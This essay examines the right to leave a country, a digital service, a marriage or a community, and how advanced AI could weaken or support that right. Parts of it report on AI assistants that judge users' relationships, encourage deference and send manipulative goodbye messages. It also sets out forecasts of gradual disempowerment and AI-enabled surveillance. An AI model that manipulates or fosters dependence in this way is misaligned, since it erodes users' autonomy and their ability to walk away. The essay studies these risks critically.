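Some of the patterns bear directly on leaving. The AI told users that people in their lives were "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told them what to do about the relationship. It also wrote complete romantic messages that users seem to have sent unchanged. Some later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Other users called the AI "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. An AI that judges a husband after hearing only his wife's account could lead her to leave a good marriage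 just as easily as to stay in a bad one.

The study is limited to single conversations, so it can't show whether anyone's wishes changed over months. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, so they came to the data with different interests. In conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, and the increase may only reflect a change in who leaves ratings.

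Competition may not solve the problem, because users gave a thumbs-up to the risky conversations more often than to conversations in general. A company that manipulates people when they try to say goodbye may annoy some of them into leaving, but hardly anyone leaves a service for being too agreeable. Sharma and colleagues add that the high ratings might reflect a lasting human wish to defer to someone, and adults are entitled to take advice.

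The study deliberately excludes most lost skills from its definition of disempowerment. A traveller who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS doesn't count as disempowered, because she still gets where she wants to go. That makes sense if the question is whether her life reflects her values. But the lost skill matters more for exit, because she can't give up GPS without getting lost. Similarly, someone who lets an AI write all her letters for ten years may be content but, in Galston's terms, less fit for any life without an AI.

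Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to influence people's wishes on a much larger scale. In their forecast, AI systems choose people's news, make most of their entertainment, and serve as their therapists, colleagues and partners. Harmful ideologies used to need human followers, so a belief that ruined its believers tended to die out with them. AI systems could keep such beliefs in circulation without human followers. If this happened, some people might never hear a fair description of a different way to live. Like the people Okin described, they would have a right to leave but be unable to imagine using it.

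### When nobody needs people to stay

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al.) centrally argues that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. People influence governments and companies openly by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but the paper suggests that this dependence may matter even more. Governments need people to pay taxes, fight and staff the offices, and companies need workers and customers, so an institution that treats people badly enough damages itself. As AI takes over the work, that restraint weakens, even if every AI does exactly what its owner asks and nobody plans to seize power.

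A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies might be in much the same position as a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its citizens. A government with oil money can pay the army and the powerful families to stay loyal, and has less need to bargain with everybody else.

The exit game leads to the same conclusion, because the state gives in only if L, the value it places on the citizen staying, is above 1. Losing her work and taxes would lower L. If she then lived on a public income funded by AI profits, L could fall below zero, because keeping her would cost more than she contributed. With L at −0.5, the state's payoff would be 1 if she left and only 0.5 if she stayed and submitted, so it would prefer her to leave.

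A state that no longer needed its citizens' labour might willingly let them leave, as East Germany did with its pensioners. But rich countries admit foreign nurses and engineers largely because they need them, and a country that no longer needed workers would see each newcomer as another person to support. Automation could therefore leave people with stronger legal rights to leave but fewer countries that would admit them.

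In the self-published book *Liberty by Design*, Fisher (2025) applies the argument to people inside institutions. He points out that soldiers can refuse to fire on civilians, and that employees can expose crimes or resign. If enough people leave an institution, it stops working. Fisher argues that full automation would remove this check and leave power with whoever gives the machines their orders. A minister who wanted to deport people illegally now needs thousands of officials to process the cases, and those officials can resign, but software could process the cases without them.

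A public income might protect people who had lost their jobs, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that it would also make citizens depend on a government that no longer depended on them. An official who could stop the payments would have great power over anyone who lived on them, and in Pettit's terms would dominate them even if the payments always came on time.

All of this is a forecast. *Gradual Disempowerment* itself reports that labour has received around 60 per cent of American national income for over a century and that consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of the economy. On those figures, American companies still depend heavily on people as workers and customers.

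The comparison with oil states is also weaker than it looks. Norway has enormous oil revenues and is one of the world's most secure democracies, probably because it was a democracy before it found the oil. That suggests institutions that are already strong can survive such a change. But even the richest oil state has always needed soldiers, clerks and builders, so there is no precedent for how a government behaves when it needs almost nobody.

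Pensioners are a better reason for doubt. Most do no paid work and receive more from the state than they pay in, yet democratic governments treat them with great care because they vote. Votes might protect everyone else in the same way. But the workers around pensioners, including the officials who send out the pensions, have parents they love and expect to grow old themselves. Kulveit and colleagues also fear that elections would continue but matter less as politicians came to rely on AI to advise them and to write and interpret laws.

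### Nowhere outside

People who lose their bargaining power can still try to live apart if they have somewhere to go. Carneiro's farmers in the Peruvian valleys did not, because mountains, desert and sea surrounded them. Several writers worry that AI could similarly leave people with nowhere to go.

AI could also close exits by raising the price of land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI systems might outbid people for land, power and raw materials, making necessities expensive even as the economy grew. Suppose that in a farming community that has never used AI, an acre is worth £300 a year to a family and £3,000 a year to a company that wants to cover it with solar panels for its computers. Nobody forces the family to sell, but their three children can't afford farms of their own, and within a generation most of the community has had to take up some other way of life.

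A government could also use AI to stop people from leaving. *Gradual Disempowerment* discusses surveillance that would let a state predict unrest and suppress it before it spread, and military units that need no soldiers. East Germans learned how many others were unhappy when colleagues failed to return from Hungary. A state that could identify those colleagues from their messages could stop them from travelling. It could also replace border guards, who have sometimes let people through without orders, with automatic gates that would stay shut. Harald Jäger, the officer in charge of the Bornholmer Strasse crossing, let the crowd through without orders on the night the Berlin Wall opened.

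In the extreme case, a single company, government or AI system would control nearly everything, and people would have no rival to switch to. Nothing close to this exists today, but the AI industry is already concentrated. Hopkins and colleagues report that a handful of well-funded organisations dominate the most advanced models, and that nearly all AI products depend on a few large providers of computing. This makes it easier to imagine one actor in control, but several firms and governments still compete, and each has strong reasons to stop the others from winning outright.

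### How AI could help people leave

AI could also make many exits easier. With a good translation tool, one of the immigrant wives Phillips describes could read the rule on domestic violence in her own language. An AI tutor might have taught Yochonon Lowen French for almost nothing. These tools would help with knowledge and fitness, two of Galston's conditions for a real exit. But they wouldn't give either person a flat or a job, and they would be of little use to a woman whose husband checks her phone.

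AI companions might help people stay away once they have left. Some people who escaped forced marriages went back to their families because they were lonely, and De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier research, in which De Freitas took part, showing that companions can relieve loneliness. Much would depend on whether people chose an app like Flourish or one that sent pleading messages whenever they went out to meet others.

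Making one's own tools is also getting cheaper. Fisher expects the cost of writing software to fall towards zero, so that programs could be made for the exact needs of one or two people. Thirty families who wanted to leave a commercial platform could then run their own system for bookings and accounts. Cheap software doesn't solve network effects, though, because a new messaging app is of little use until other people join it.

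People can also run some models themselves. Hopkins and colleagues mention developers who release complete models for public use. Once a user has downloaded one, no company can retire it, change its personality or add a manipulative goodbye, which is much of what the #keep4o protesters wanted. But the user needs a computer powerful enough to run it, and the model may fall behind the newest ones. Free models could also make monoculture worse if ten thousand employers downloaded the same one.

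Competition between developers helps too. A user who dislikes PolyBuzz can try Chai, where manipulative replies were less than a quarter as common. But competition protects people's choice of AI provider better than it protects their choice to live without AI. Kulveit and colleagues think competition will displace people, because a firm that insists on human decisions will lose business to a faster one that doesn't, and governments will likewise fear falling behind.

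People disagree about whether AI will ever replace nearly all human work. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved into new jobs that the machines couldn't do. Kulveit and colleagues accept this history but think AI may be different, because it could also learn the new jobs. Sceptics can answer that patients may still want a human nurse, that laws may require a human judge, and that physical work may prove harder to automate than office work.

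The exit game suggests that AI wouldn't have to replace people completely for the argument to hold, because a citizen loses her leverage once L falls below 1, even if she is still of some use. People would also lose leverage at different times. If AI could translate but not rewire a house, translators would lose theirs while electricians kept it. The electricians could protect the translators only as long as the government had to treat both groups alike.

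### What evidence would tell us more

Researchers would need to follow people who had decided to quit companion apps. If users of manipulative apps returned more often over the next six months than users of an app like Flourish, the tactics would be doing more than prolonging conversations. To test whether stored memories keep people from switching, researchers could compare new users of a service with people who had used it for years and liked it equally well. If both groups switched just as readily when a better rival appeared, stored memories would not be much of a barrier.

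In hiring, the figure of 25 applications is a useful starting point. It should rise if employers settle on the same few models, and fall towards 10 if they choose different models or return to their own judgement.

An experiment could test whether AI changes people's wish to leave by giving people who are unsure about a job or a relationship either an AI or a human adviser, then asking them a year later what they did and whether they regret it. Levitt's coin-toss study followed undecided people similarly. Frequent regret in the AI group would support the worry, while less regret than in the human group would count strongly against it.

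The forecast about work is harder to check early. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital, and the fraction of major company decisions that AI systems make. A long fall in labour's share of income would support their argument, especially if governments that relied less on taxing workers also began to treat workers worse. If labour's share stayed near 60 per cent while AI did far more of the work, the argument would look much weaker. Wages alone could mislead, because in their simplified model wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

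The Amish could provide an early test of whether people can still live differently after AI has transformed the economy around them. They want very little of the new technology, but they need farmland, hospitals and customers. If young Amish couples can still buy a farm and sell what it produces, at least one group will have kept that option.

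## What can keep an exit open in practice?

People who want to leave face different obstacles, and a protection that removes one usually leaves the others in place. A passport is no use to an emigrant who can't afford the ticket. A woman who can download all her messages may still have nobody to write to on a new service. When Yochonon Lowen left the Tash, money would have helped him pay his rent, but he still couldn't have read the lease.

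### Getting past the border

Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty with more than 170 member states, made the United Nations declaration's freedom to leave any country legally binding. Governments may limit it only to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or other people's rights. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, explains in *General Comment No. 27* (1999) that a restriction must rest on a law with precise criteria, be necessary, and be the least intrusive measure that would work. A government can sometimes keep someone in the country because they are awaiting trial, but not merely because they know state secrets.

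The committee also says that the right to leave includes a right to get a passport, because people need one to travel. Its list of improper obstacles includes fees far above the cost of the document, demands for a supporting letter from an employer or relative, and the expulsion of applicants' children from school. Governments must also protect people from private interference, so on this reading a state fails in its duty if it lets husbands confiscate their wives' passports.

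The committee can criticise a government but can't make it open its border. Slipowitz, White and Gorokhovskaia (2024), in *No Way In or Out*, a Freedom House report, counted at least 55 governments that restrict movement to punish or control people they see as threats. These governments ban travel, revoke citizenship, withhold documents and refuse consular services. Index on Censorship's *How governments are weaponising travel bans to silence dissent* (2026) describes Salma Al-Shehab, a doctoral student at Leeds whom Saudi Arabia imprisoned for tweets supporting women's rights. When Saudi Arabia released her, it banned her from travelling for eight years, which ended any hope of finishing her degree in Britain. Belarus pressures dissidents who have already left by refusing to renew their passports.

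China widened its powers to stop people from leaving the country on 15 September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026), a new decree lets officials bar citizens from leaving for up to three years over vaguely defined acts abroad that endanger national security or interests. Officials can also stop people who break technology-export rules in ways that may threaten the country's industrial or technological security, and in some cases they don't have to tell the person about the ban. In March, the authorities stopped the founders of the AI company Manus from leaving, and they later blocked its sale to Facebook. East Germany stopped its doctors from leaving for a similar reason.

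Chinese authorities reply that the rules target high-risk individuals and protect travellers from scams, according to NDTV Profit's *China's New Travel Rules Explained*. The article also cites the campaign group Safeguard Defenders, which found that mentions of exit bans in a Supreme Court database rose from 89 in 2016 to 188,760 in 2025. The share of civil verdicts mentioning them rose from about 0.23 per cent in 2019 to 7.3 per cent, so the increase isn't only due to courts publishing more cases. Because these are civil verdicts, many of the bans probably concern debts rather than dissent. China signed the covenant in 1998 but never ratified it, so the committee has no way to hold Beijing to Article 12.

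Even if her government obeys Article 12 perfectly, an emigrant still has to find a country that will admit her. Other states' entry rules can also block her before she leaves. Many countries fine airlines for bringing in passengers without the right papers, so a check-in clerk who fears a fine can stop a refugee as effectively as a border guard. The committee asks governments to report such fines where they affect the right to leave, but it doesn't forbid them.

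### Taking one's data along

People who switch companies may lose what they have built up with the old one. Since 2018, Article 20 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has let people ask a company for the personal data they provided, in a machine-readable format. They can also have the company send the data directly to a rival where this is technically feasible.

The right doesn't cover what a company has inferred about someone. The woman who spent three years telling an AI assistant about her diabetes and her mother's care could take the messages she typed, but probably not the profile the company derived from them. A rival could rebuild much of that profile from the messages, so she might still avoid most of the 40 hours of explaining. The files may also be hard to use. When Janis Wong and Tristan Henderson made 230 portability requests to a wide range of organisations,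 they received files in many formats, some of which didn't meet the regulation's requirements.

Taking a copy of her data also doesn't move her friends to the new service. In the messaging example, a person who left alone got 5 instead of 12 because everyone else stayed. If the law required the old service to pass messages to and from the new one, she could still reach the other 100 users after leaving and would get 5 + (100 × 0.1) = 15. She would then gain by leaving even if nobody followed.

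The EU's Digital Markets Act, which has applied to the largest technology companies since March 2024, is meant to make it easier to leave their services. It requires Meta to connect WhatsApp and Messenger to other messaging services that ask, beginning with texts between two people. Covered companies must also let users change default apps, export their data continuously and cancel without undue difficulty. In November 2025 Meta announced that WhatsApp would connect to two little-known services, BirdyChat and Haiket. The better-known Signal and Threema had said they didn't want to connect because they were worried about their users' privacy.

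WhatsApp users also have to opt in before outsiders can reach them. If only 20 of the 100 did so, the woman would get 5 + (20 × 0.1) = 7 by leaving, still less than the 12 she has now. A connection between services therefore helps people leave only if most of those who stay turn it on, and they have little reason to do so.

The best evidence that such rules work comes from an older rule that, from November 2003, let Americans keep their mobile number when they changed phone company. Minjung Park found that within seven months the price of the largest call plans had fallen by about 7 per cent, and the price of the smallest by about 1 per cent. Customers who never switched could get these lower prices too, as Hirschman would have expected where companies lose money when people leave.

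The evidence on search engines is less encouraging. In an experiment with American Google users, Hunt Allcott and colleagues found that making people actively choose a search engine raised the share using Bing by only 1.1 percentage points. When the researchers instead paid people to use Bing for two weeks, 33 per cent of those who accepted wanted to keep using it. Changing a search engine takes a few clicks, so the difficulty of switching can't have held many of them back. They had not known what Bing was like, so on a small scale they lacked the knowledge that Galston's condition requires.

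Business customers have stronger rights on paper. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has let companies leave a cloud provider with at most two months' notice, after which the provider normally has 30 days to complete the move. From 12 January 2027, providers must stop charging for the switch. Britain's competition authority found in 2025 that fewer than 1 per cent of cloud customers changed provider in a year. Fees are part of the reason, but a firm that built its software around one provider's tools also has to rewrite it before leaving. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to relax the switching rules for custom-made services, which are often the hardest to move.

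### Keeping the old way open

Portability helps people move between providers of the same thing, but it doesn't help someone who would rather pay in coins or speak to a clerk. That person needs the shop to keep taking coins or the office to keep a clerk.

To keep cash usable, the law has to ensure that people can withdraw it, shops accept it and businesses can deposit it. In Britain, a 2023 law lets the financial regulator make banks fill gaps in people's access to cash, but shops may still refuse it. In Norway, most shops have had to accept cash from consumers since October 2024. Slovakia added a right to pay in cash to its constitution in 2023, and Hungary did the same in 2025. But shops that must accept cash also need somewhere to deposit it, and if banks keep closing their counters, shop owners will resent the duty and quietly evade it.

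Some Swiss cantons protect a general right to live offline. In June 2023, 94 per cent of voters in Geneva approved a constitutional right to "digital integrity", which includes a right to an offline life and protection from the abuse of personal data. Neuchâtel added a similar right in November 2024, with more than 90 per cent in favour. Both clauses are broad, and they apply more directly to cantonal authorities than to a private bank or bus company. The votes show that the principle is popular, but it is hard to find evidence that either clause has kept a particular service counter open.

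A narrower court ruling may do more to keep an exit open. In June 2022 France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, ruled that the government could not require foreigners to apply for residence permits online unless it helped those who struggled and offered another way to apply to those who still couldn't manage. An applicant who was unable to submit the online form can cite that ruling before a judge.

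Legislators have begun to write similar rules for AI. *The Right to Human Contact* (2026), from the Russian news site www1.ru, reports that Russia's digital ministry is drafting a rule that would require companies to warn customers that a service uses AI and transfer them to a person on request. Several American states have concentrated on the warning. Michigan Public (2025) describes a Utah law that requires a chatbot to answer truthfully when a customer of a state-regulated business asks whether it is human. Disclosure has to come first because customers can't refuse a machine they mistake for a person, but they also need a person to turn to once they know.

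Europeans already have a limited right to have a person involved in important decisions about them. Article 22 of the GDPR protects them from decisions with legal or similarly serious effects that a computer makes alone, unless a contract requires it, a law authorises it or they have explicitly agreed. Under the contract and consent exceptions, they can still insist that a person review the decision. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction* connects this right to dignity. Deciding someone's fate puts the decider above that person, so leaving the decision to a machine may suggest that the machine ranks above them. Human review would do little to correct that impression if the reviewer simply approved whatever the computer recommended.

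### A right to refuse AI

Some writers argue for a general right to refuse AI, not limited to particular services. The most developed legal argument is in Da Ros (2025), *Il diritto di rifiutare l'intelligenza artificiale*, which draws on Italian and European law. She finds three grounds for refusal that constitutions already protect: the environment, because AI uses a lot of energy and water; human dignity, especially in medical care; and freedom of thought.

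Da Ros starts from an argument that legal scholars have begun to make, that people are entitled to benefit from AI just as they are entitled to share in the benefits of science. If patients and clients have such a right, doctors and lawyers may become obliged to use AI. She cites an Ontario court that in 2018 criticised a lawyer's bill for legal research, saying AI would have cut his preparation time significantly. She observes that new duties produce new objectors, and Italy already lets people refuse military service, abortion work and animal experiments on grounds of conscience. She would let people refuse AI in a similar way.

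She admits that existing law doesn't go this far. The EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to decide not to use it in a given case, but it creates no general right to refuse. She also concedes that such a right would cause practical difficulties in fields such as medicine. She answers that a doctor who refuses AI isn't refusing to treat anyone, because ordinary methods still work.

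That answer gets weaker as the technology improves. In a Swedish trial with about 80,000 women, AI support cut radiologists' work in reading mammograms by 44 per cent without reducing the number of cancers they found. A radiologist who objects to AI would therefore be asking her colleagues to do more work and perhaps her patients to accept a worse test. A patient who refuses AI for herself has a stronger claim, since she bears the medical risk. *Should we have a right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning* (2020) supports such a right for patients but rejects basing it on their rational interests, because somebody would then have to judge each patient's ideology or religion.

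Other advocates propose less formal approaches. Kane (2026), in *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?*, takes medical research as a model, where volunteers learn what a study involves and can usually withdraw at any time. She thinks present opt-outs offer false choices. For example, someone can switch off location tracking in a social media app while their taxi app still records where they are. If they give up the phone instead, they lose touch with people. Paris (2026), in *People Have the Right to Refuse AI*, calls on people to stop using AI and divest from it, without proposing any new law. Paris argues that AI won't become ubiquitous if enough people do this.

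King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports that 42 per cent of 2,055 British adults surveyed in June 2026 said they deliberately limited how much AI they used. Privacy and security were the most common reason, followed by a preference for carrying on as before. Seventy per cent thought that avoiding AI would be difficult or impossible even if they wanted to. These answers suggest that a large minority would like less AI than they get, but they don't show how many people want a legal right to refuse it. Someone who keeps chatbots away from her work files may not care whether a computer sorts her post.

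*Down with AI doom* (Devlin, 2026) quotes a respondent who distinguished between no longer using AI and no longer being exposed to it. A person can stop using AI on her own, for example by writing her own letters. To keep a model from judging her loan application, she needs a rule that binds the bank. No right could let her live in a town where nobody else uses AI unless the other residents agreed.

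Workers have sometimes won such agreements. *The World Is Already Resisting AI* (Molnar, 2026) describes a Japanese union that petitioned a Tokyo labour commission to make IBM disclose the AI data it used in setting wages, and won a favourable settlement. IBM had to deal with all of the union's members at once, an advantage that a single objector lacks. Computer Weekly (2026) considers the wider effect of such campaigns unclear. It also cites the researcher Blair Attard-Frost, who says that opting out for personal reasons doesn't challenge how AI is governed unless it is part of an organised effort.

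The main objection to all these rights is that parallel systems cost money that most people would rather spend on something else. Suppose a bank's AI answers a query for 50p and a member of staff answers it for £5. If 5 per cent of customers ask for a person, the average cost rises from 50p to about 73p. If 40 per cent do, it rises to £2.30, and the bank will recover the money from all its customers, including poor ones who were content with the AI. It could instead charge extra for a human, but then only people who could afford the fee would have the choice. Or it could comply with the law only technically, by providing one employee and making customers queue for two hours.

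A sensible rule would therefore be selective. The case for requiring a human alternative is strong where people can't go elsewhere and a mistake could take away their income or home or damage their health, as with disability benefits, but weak for restaurant bookings. Companies that must provide the alternative should also have to keep the wait reasonable, which inspectors can easily measure. The cost objection is weakest when few people want a human, because the total cost is then small and those few are likely to include people who can't manage otherwise.

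### Enough money to say no

All these protections assume that a person could live without whatever she is leaving. A worker with no savings may know of better employers but be unable to get by for the month between jobs. The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs argued in *Real Freedom for All* (1995) that freedom requires the means to act as well as permission. He proposed paying everyone the highest basic income an economy can sustain, whether or not they work.

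Karl Widerquist, a philosopher and economist, made the link to exit explicit in *Independence, Propertylessness, and Basic Income* (2013), which defends freedom as "the power to say no". He reasoned that if land had no owners, anyone could refuse to work for others and live by hunting or farming, much as Carneiro's defeated villagers could clear another patch of forest. Governments now enforce property rights over nearly all land, so a person without property must serve someone who has some, even if she may be able to turn down any particular employer. Widerquist concluded that property owners owe her an unconditional income large enough to live on.

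Widerquist's argument also answers the familiar complaint that a basic income would make workers support people who prefer to surf all day. In his view, the income is a payment rather than a gift, which other people owe the surfer for fencing off the land he could have lived on.

Experiments partly support the claim that money helps people refuse. Eva Vivalt and colleagues studied a programme that paid 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years and a comparison group $50 a month. The recipients worked about 1.3 hours less each week than the comparison group, so they turned down some work. But on average they didn't end up in better jobs, as they might have if they had used the money to hold out for good ones. Three years may be too short to test the idea, since someone who knows the payments will stop can't safely give up a career.

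Whether a guaranteed income helps people leave marriages is less certain. Researchers on a large experiment in Seattle and Denver in the 1970s reported that couples who received one were more likely to separate than couples who did not. Glen Cain and Douglas Wissoker reanalysed the data in 1990 and found no such effect.

A deeper objection is that people who get an income from the order they want to leave still depend on that order. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 the governor, facing a budget deficit, cut the payment to about half of what the usual formula would have given, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Alaska's constitution protects the fund's capital but doesn't guarantee anyone a dividend. Voters can punish a governor for such a cut, but they couldn't punish a government that no longer needed their work or their votes.

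Payments can also stop or lose value when people move away. An Alaskan who leaves the state for good loses the dividend. Britain pays state pensions to people who retire to Canada or Australia but doesn't raise them each year as it does for pensioners at home, so they lose value as prices rise. A basic income on these terms would help a woman leave her husband or her employer, but it would also discourage her from emigrating.

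Widerquist's argument survives this objection in part. Someone who depends on a distant treasury that pays everybody the same is freer than someone who depends on a husband who can withhold the housekeeping money after a quarrel. Means-tested benefits give a caseworker some of the husband's power, and an unconditional income removes it. To be independent of the treasury as well, people would need to own something the government couldn't easily take away, such as land, tools, or shares in a fund outside its control. A government can confiscate land too, but that is harder than stopping a payment, because it has to send somebody to take the land and can stop a payment by doing nothing.

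### Peoples who have never made contact

A few peoples live almost entirely outside the modern economy, and governments protect them by keeping everyone else away. India bars boats from approaching North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, whose inhabitants have driven off visitors with arrows and killed an American missionary in 2018. Brazil stopped seeking contact with isolated groups in 1987. Its officials now try to keep loggers and miners out of the forests where these groups live, and make contact only in an emergency or when a group leaves the forest on its own.

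The strongest reason for these policies is disease. Isolated peoples have little immunity to common infections, and about half of the Nahua of Peru died in the years after loggers reached them in 1984. Contact also can't be undone once children have caught measles and adults have come to depend on steel tools and rice, whereas a government that leaves a group alone can still choose to make contact later.

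But members of these groups can't know what they are forgoing. A mother on North Sentinel whose child is dying of an infection has never heard of antibiotics, so her people's hostility to strangers is hardly an informed refusal of medicine. By Galston's standard, she has no meaningful right of exit. Yet nobody can tell her about antibiotics without coming close enough to give her influenza. Okin's worry also applies, because the arrows show only what the archers want, and no outsider knows whether everyone else on the island agrees.

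The anthropologists Robert Walker and Kim Hill argued in *Science* in 2015 that governments should plan careful contact with isolated groups, with doctors who stay for as long as people need them. They thought these groups were unlikely to survive in the long run, since outsiders would reach them anyway, probably without doctors. Hill has said that people who came out of isolation told him they had stayed hidden mostly out of fear. Survival International, which campaigns for tribal peoples, answers that contact has usually been a catastrophe and that the remedy is to enforce these peoples' land rights.

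The two positions differ most over who should make the first move. A no-contact policy doesn't forbid isolated people to leave. In 2014 a small group walked out of the forest in the Brazilian state of Acre and reported that outsiders had attacked them. They soon caught influenza, and government medical staff treated them. If officials keep loggers out and a medical team within reach, members of such a group can come out when they choose and have a fair chance of surviving contact. People on North Sentinel Island would also have to cross open sea to leave.

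## What would a world built around the right to leave look like?

Several writers have proposed applying something like Brazil's policy towards isolated peoples to the whole world. Communities could live as strictly or as oddly as they liked, but a common framework would stop them from attacking one another or keeping anyone who wanted to leave.

### Nozick's imagined worlds

Robert Nozick gave this idea its best-known form in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He asks readers to imagine any world they would like to live in, with any inhabitants they like. The world then comes into existence, but everyone in it can also imagine a different world and move there. If a man imagines a world where he is king over a thousand servants, they will soon leave, because they can imagine the same palace without him. Nozick doesn't let anyone get around this by describing the inhabitants as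 people who want above all to live there.

People keep imagining new worlds and moving to them until they reach one that Nozick calls stable. A world is stable if nobody in it can imagine another that she would prefer and that its other inhabitants would also choose to stay in. No group in a stable world would do better on its own, because any group that would have done so would already have left.

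Suppose nine people on an island can grow 90 sacks of grain a year, and ten can grow 100. If the tenth demands 15 sacks, the others get about 9.4 each, so they would be better off without her, with 10 each. If they give her only 5, another group of nine can offer her 8 and still gain from having her. Offers like this push her share towards 10, which is what she adds. People in a stable world therefore get roughly what their presence is worth to the others, so nobody can exploit anyone.

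But someone too ill to work may add nothing the others want. In the model she can imagine a world full of people who would love to look after her, but in reality she has to find them. Nozick acknowledged this difference between the model and the real world, and he listed others. Communities get in one another's way, it takes time and money to learn what life is like elsewhere, and some communities will try to stop their members from finding out.

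He still thought the real world should come as close to the model as it can. People differ too much for one way of life to suit them all, which he illustrated with a long list of names that included Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor and the baseball player Yogi Berra. Nobody knows enough to design the best community in advance, so he preferred to let people try many and see which ones their members abandon. The framework is a minimal state, which protects people against force, theft and fraud and enforces contracts. Communities inside it can be communist or puritan if their members accept the rules.

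The economist James Buchanan found this unpersuasive because Nozick assumed that people have rights without explaining where the rights come from. Buchanan derived all rights from agreements. He described slavery as a bargain between very unequal parties, and he wanted reforms to have the consent of everyone who held rights under the existing arrangement. Meadowcroft (2023), in *Exchanges with and without the sword*, shows that on these terms slaves could go free only if their owners agreed. Meadowcroft would instead put the right to leave ahead of any agreement, and ask whether people would stay in each arrangement if they could walk away.

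### Two archipelagos

Chandran Kukathas gives the framework an even smaller role in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). Nozick's minimal state enforces the same basic rights for everybody, whereas Kukathas describes many authorities that tolerate one another, much as independent countries do, without any of them enforcing a shared idea of justice. But Meadowcroft points out that a right of exit doesn't settle whether any other community has to admit people who leave, or whether outsiders have a duty to rescue people who can't.

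Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, developed the framework much further in his essay *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). He was trying to solve a problem with the liberal rule that people may do as they like unless they harm others. If harm means only violence and theft, the rule doesn't cover things like cigarette advertising, which leads more people to smoke without forcing anyone to. If harm includes indirect effects on society, people can use the rule to ban almost anything, from gay marriage to home schooling. Alexander's example was an open box of doughnuts in the doctors' lounge when he was on a diet. He didn't think anyone should ban doughnuts, but he could see why some people would want to live where nobody left doughnuts out.

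In his story, a wizard reveals an unknown archipelago and gives a free ship to any group large enough to settle an island. Each community writes a charter and admits people who agree with it. A united government, UniGov, then takes on the jobs that the communities can't do for themselves:

- It runs an army, which every community helps pay for, to stop them from invading one another.
- It stops harm that crosses borders, such as carbon emissions.
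- It keeps out unwanted media. If a community wants to live without television, nobody else may send it any.
- It gives anyone who wants to leave a free ticket, and punishes people who try to stop them.
- It enforces strict laws on how parents raise children, and sends a teacher to tell every child about the other communities and how to reach them.
- It collects taxes, including an extra one from families who use a community's expensive schools and then move somewhere cheaper.

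UniGov runs the capital directly and admits anybody to it. Alexander notes that Nozick proposed something similar as a libertarian utopia, but thinks it could appeal just as much to conservatives who want close-knit towns and leftists who want to escape oppression.

### After advanced AI

Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, argues that Nozick's vision has become the nearest thing to a consensus about a good future among AI alignment researchers and effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* suggests one reason for its appeal is that liberal pluralists can describe conditions for living together without knowing which future is best. The survey also warns that exit could become hard to define. For example, someone who sets off for another star may arrive to find that the society she chose has changed beyond recognition.

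Ramsahoye sorts possible futures by how well each culture keeps its identity over time and how easily people and ideas cross between cultures.

| | Borders mostly closed | Borders mostly open |
|---|---|---|
| Cultures keep their identity | Sealed communities that nobody can leave | Many cultures, with people moving between them |
| Cultures lose their identity | Stagnation everywhere | One culture everywhere |

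One culture could take over without anyone planning it, if AI made its beliefs spread so easily that they displaced the rest. A country with a long lead in AI could also impose its values on everybody else. Governments that feared either outcome might start by using AI to screen messages from abroad, then worry that migrants were carrying foreign influence, and finally let nobody in or out. In the extreme case, governments could shape people from the beginning never to want to leave, which Nozick's model forbids.

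Ramsahoye hopes for borders that let people and ideas through but protect a culture from hostile takeover. This is hard because the same measures can do good or harm. A filter that blocks manipulative propaganda can also block letters from a sister who has left. The mind-shaping technologies are speculative, but governments already censor the internet and stop citizens from travelling.

Hope and Ludlow (2025), in *Farewell to Westphalia*, propose communities that need no territory. People would join online, wherever they lived, and keep common records and funds on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers share and no single one controls. They also describe how such a community could trap people. A programmer who grew up in one might have her pension there, her savings in the community's own currency, and only fellow members as clients. She could resign immediately, but leaving could ruin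 her financially. If she holds her savings in bitcoin, the community can hardly stop her from taking them. If she has committed them to a smart contract, a program that releases money only when certain conditions are met, the community may be able to keep them.

Hope and Ludlow would let people give up a great deal, even music, but never the right to leave. They conclude that people can't give up the right to learn about other communities either, because someone who knows of no alternative can't use the right to leave. They would let a community tell its members that the outside world is depraved, but not stop them from looking at it. Even someone who volunteered to be a slave would keep the right to a basic education, and might have to put down a deposit large enough to start again elsewhere.

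Nozick, by contrast, thought a free system would allow people to sell themselves into slavery. Hope and Ludlow object, much as Bertram did to Otsuka, that such a decision makes people prisoners of their past selves. Their position suits a world built around exit much better. If people could sign away the right to leave, a framework might begin with a hundred communities that anyone could leave, and a generation later nobody could leave any of them. The deposit is less convincing, because people who would consider becoming slaves are unlikely to have any savings. A fund that all the communities paid into would protect them better.

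### The authority nobody can leave

A framework can guarantee exit from a community only if it is stronger than every community, and then nobody can leave the framework. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* points out that nobody has to force people to cooperate when they benefit from it. But a powerful leader who wants to keep his followers has no such reason to let them go. In the exit game, rulers treat people well when they need them and could lose them. UniGov lacks this incentive because nobody can leave it, and with an army of machines it might not need anyone either.

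Dividing enforcement among several agencies might not last. Earlier in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick argued that if people hired rival agencies to protect them, one agency or alliance would probably come to dominate each area. Hope and Ludlow put more trust in software. A program could release a member's savings as soon as she resigned, with no official to bribe. But it couldn't free her if someone had locked her in a room, and Hope and Ludlow concede that no such system is ever completely decentralised.

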